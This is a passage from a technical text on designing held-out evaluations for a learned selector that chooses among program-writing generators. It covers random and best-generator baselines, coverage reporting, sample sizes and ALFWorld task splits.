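Each test should be repeated with a different generator, task type or domain held out. In the task-type and domain tests, a language model can still write and improve programs for the new tasks, as long as the selector stays frozen. All the methods should then use the same finished programs, so that any difference in success comes from their choices.

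A selector should at least outperform random choice. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies a similar check to the top 20 models from each of two general reward-model leaderboards, excluding any that ranked answers no better than chance on the target benchmark's training questions.

When some generators are much better than others, a selector can beat random choice and still do worse than always using the best generator. Suppose three generators succeed alone on 60%, 50% and 10% of tasks. Random choice succeeds 40% of the time if each task needs only one choice. A selector that succeeds 55% of the time beats random choice, but always using the first generator would succeed more often and take less compute. Designers should identify the best generator on separate tasks, to avoid picking one that was merely lucky on the test tasks.

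The evaluation should also compare the selector with a current general model that judges the same candidates, given a short summary of past successes and failures in its prompt. Including the untrained version of the selector would show whether training helped in the new setting.

For tasks with a single choice, designers should report coverage along with the success rate. If a new generator lowers coverage from 90% to 70%, the success rate may fall even though the selector chooses as well as before. For a household task with many choices, designers can measure coverage at individual steps by restoring the simulator and trying each plan.

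If the selector and a baseline get different results on 20% of tasks, and the selector leads by 5 points overall, these tests need about 320 tasks to measure the lead with a standard error of 2.5 points. ALFWorld has only 21 unseen cooling tasks, but its training set contains another 533. When cooling is the held-out type, the selector has not trained on any of these, so designers can test on most of them and keep a few for improving the programs.

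If the selector works with new generators and task types but fails in a new domain, designers can train a separate one for each domain. The training may be quick. The short-search selector in *TRACE* took about four minutes to train on one graphics processor, once the texts had been converted to numbers. Collecting attempts and finding out which ones succeeded usually takes the most work, and in a domain without a simulator or automatic checker, it may take more work than the selector saves.
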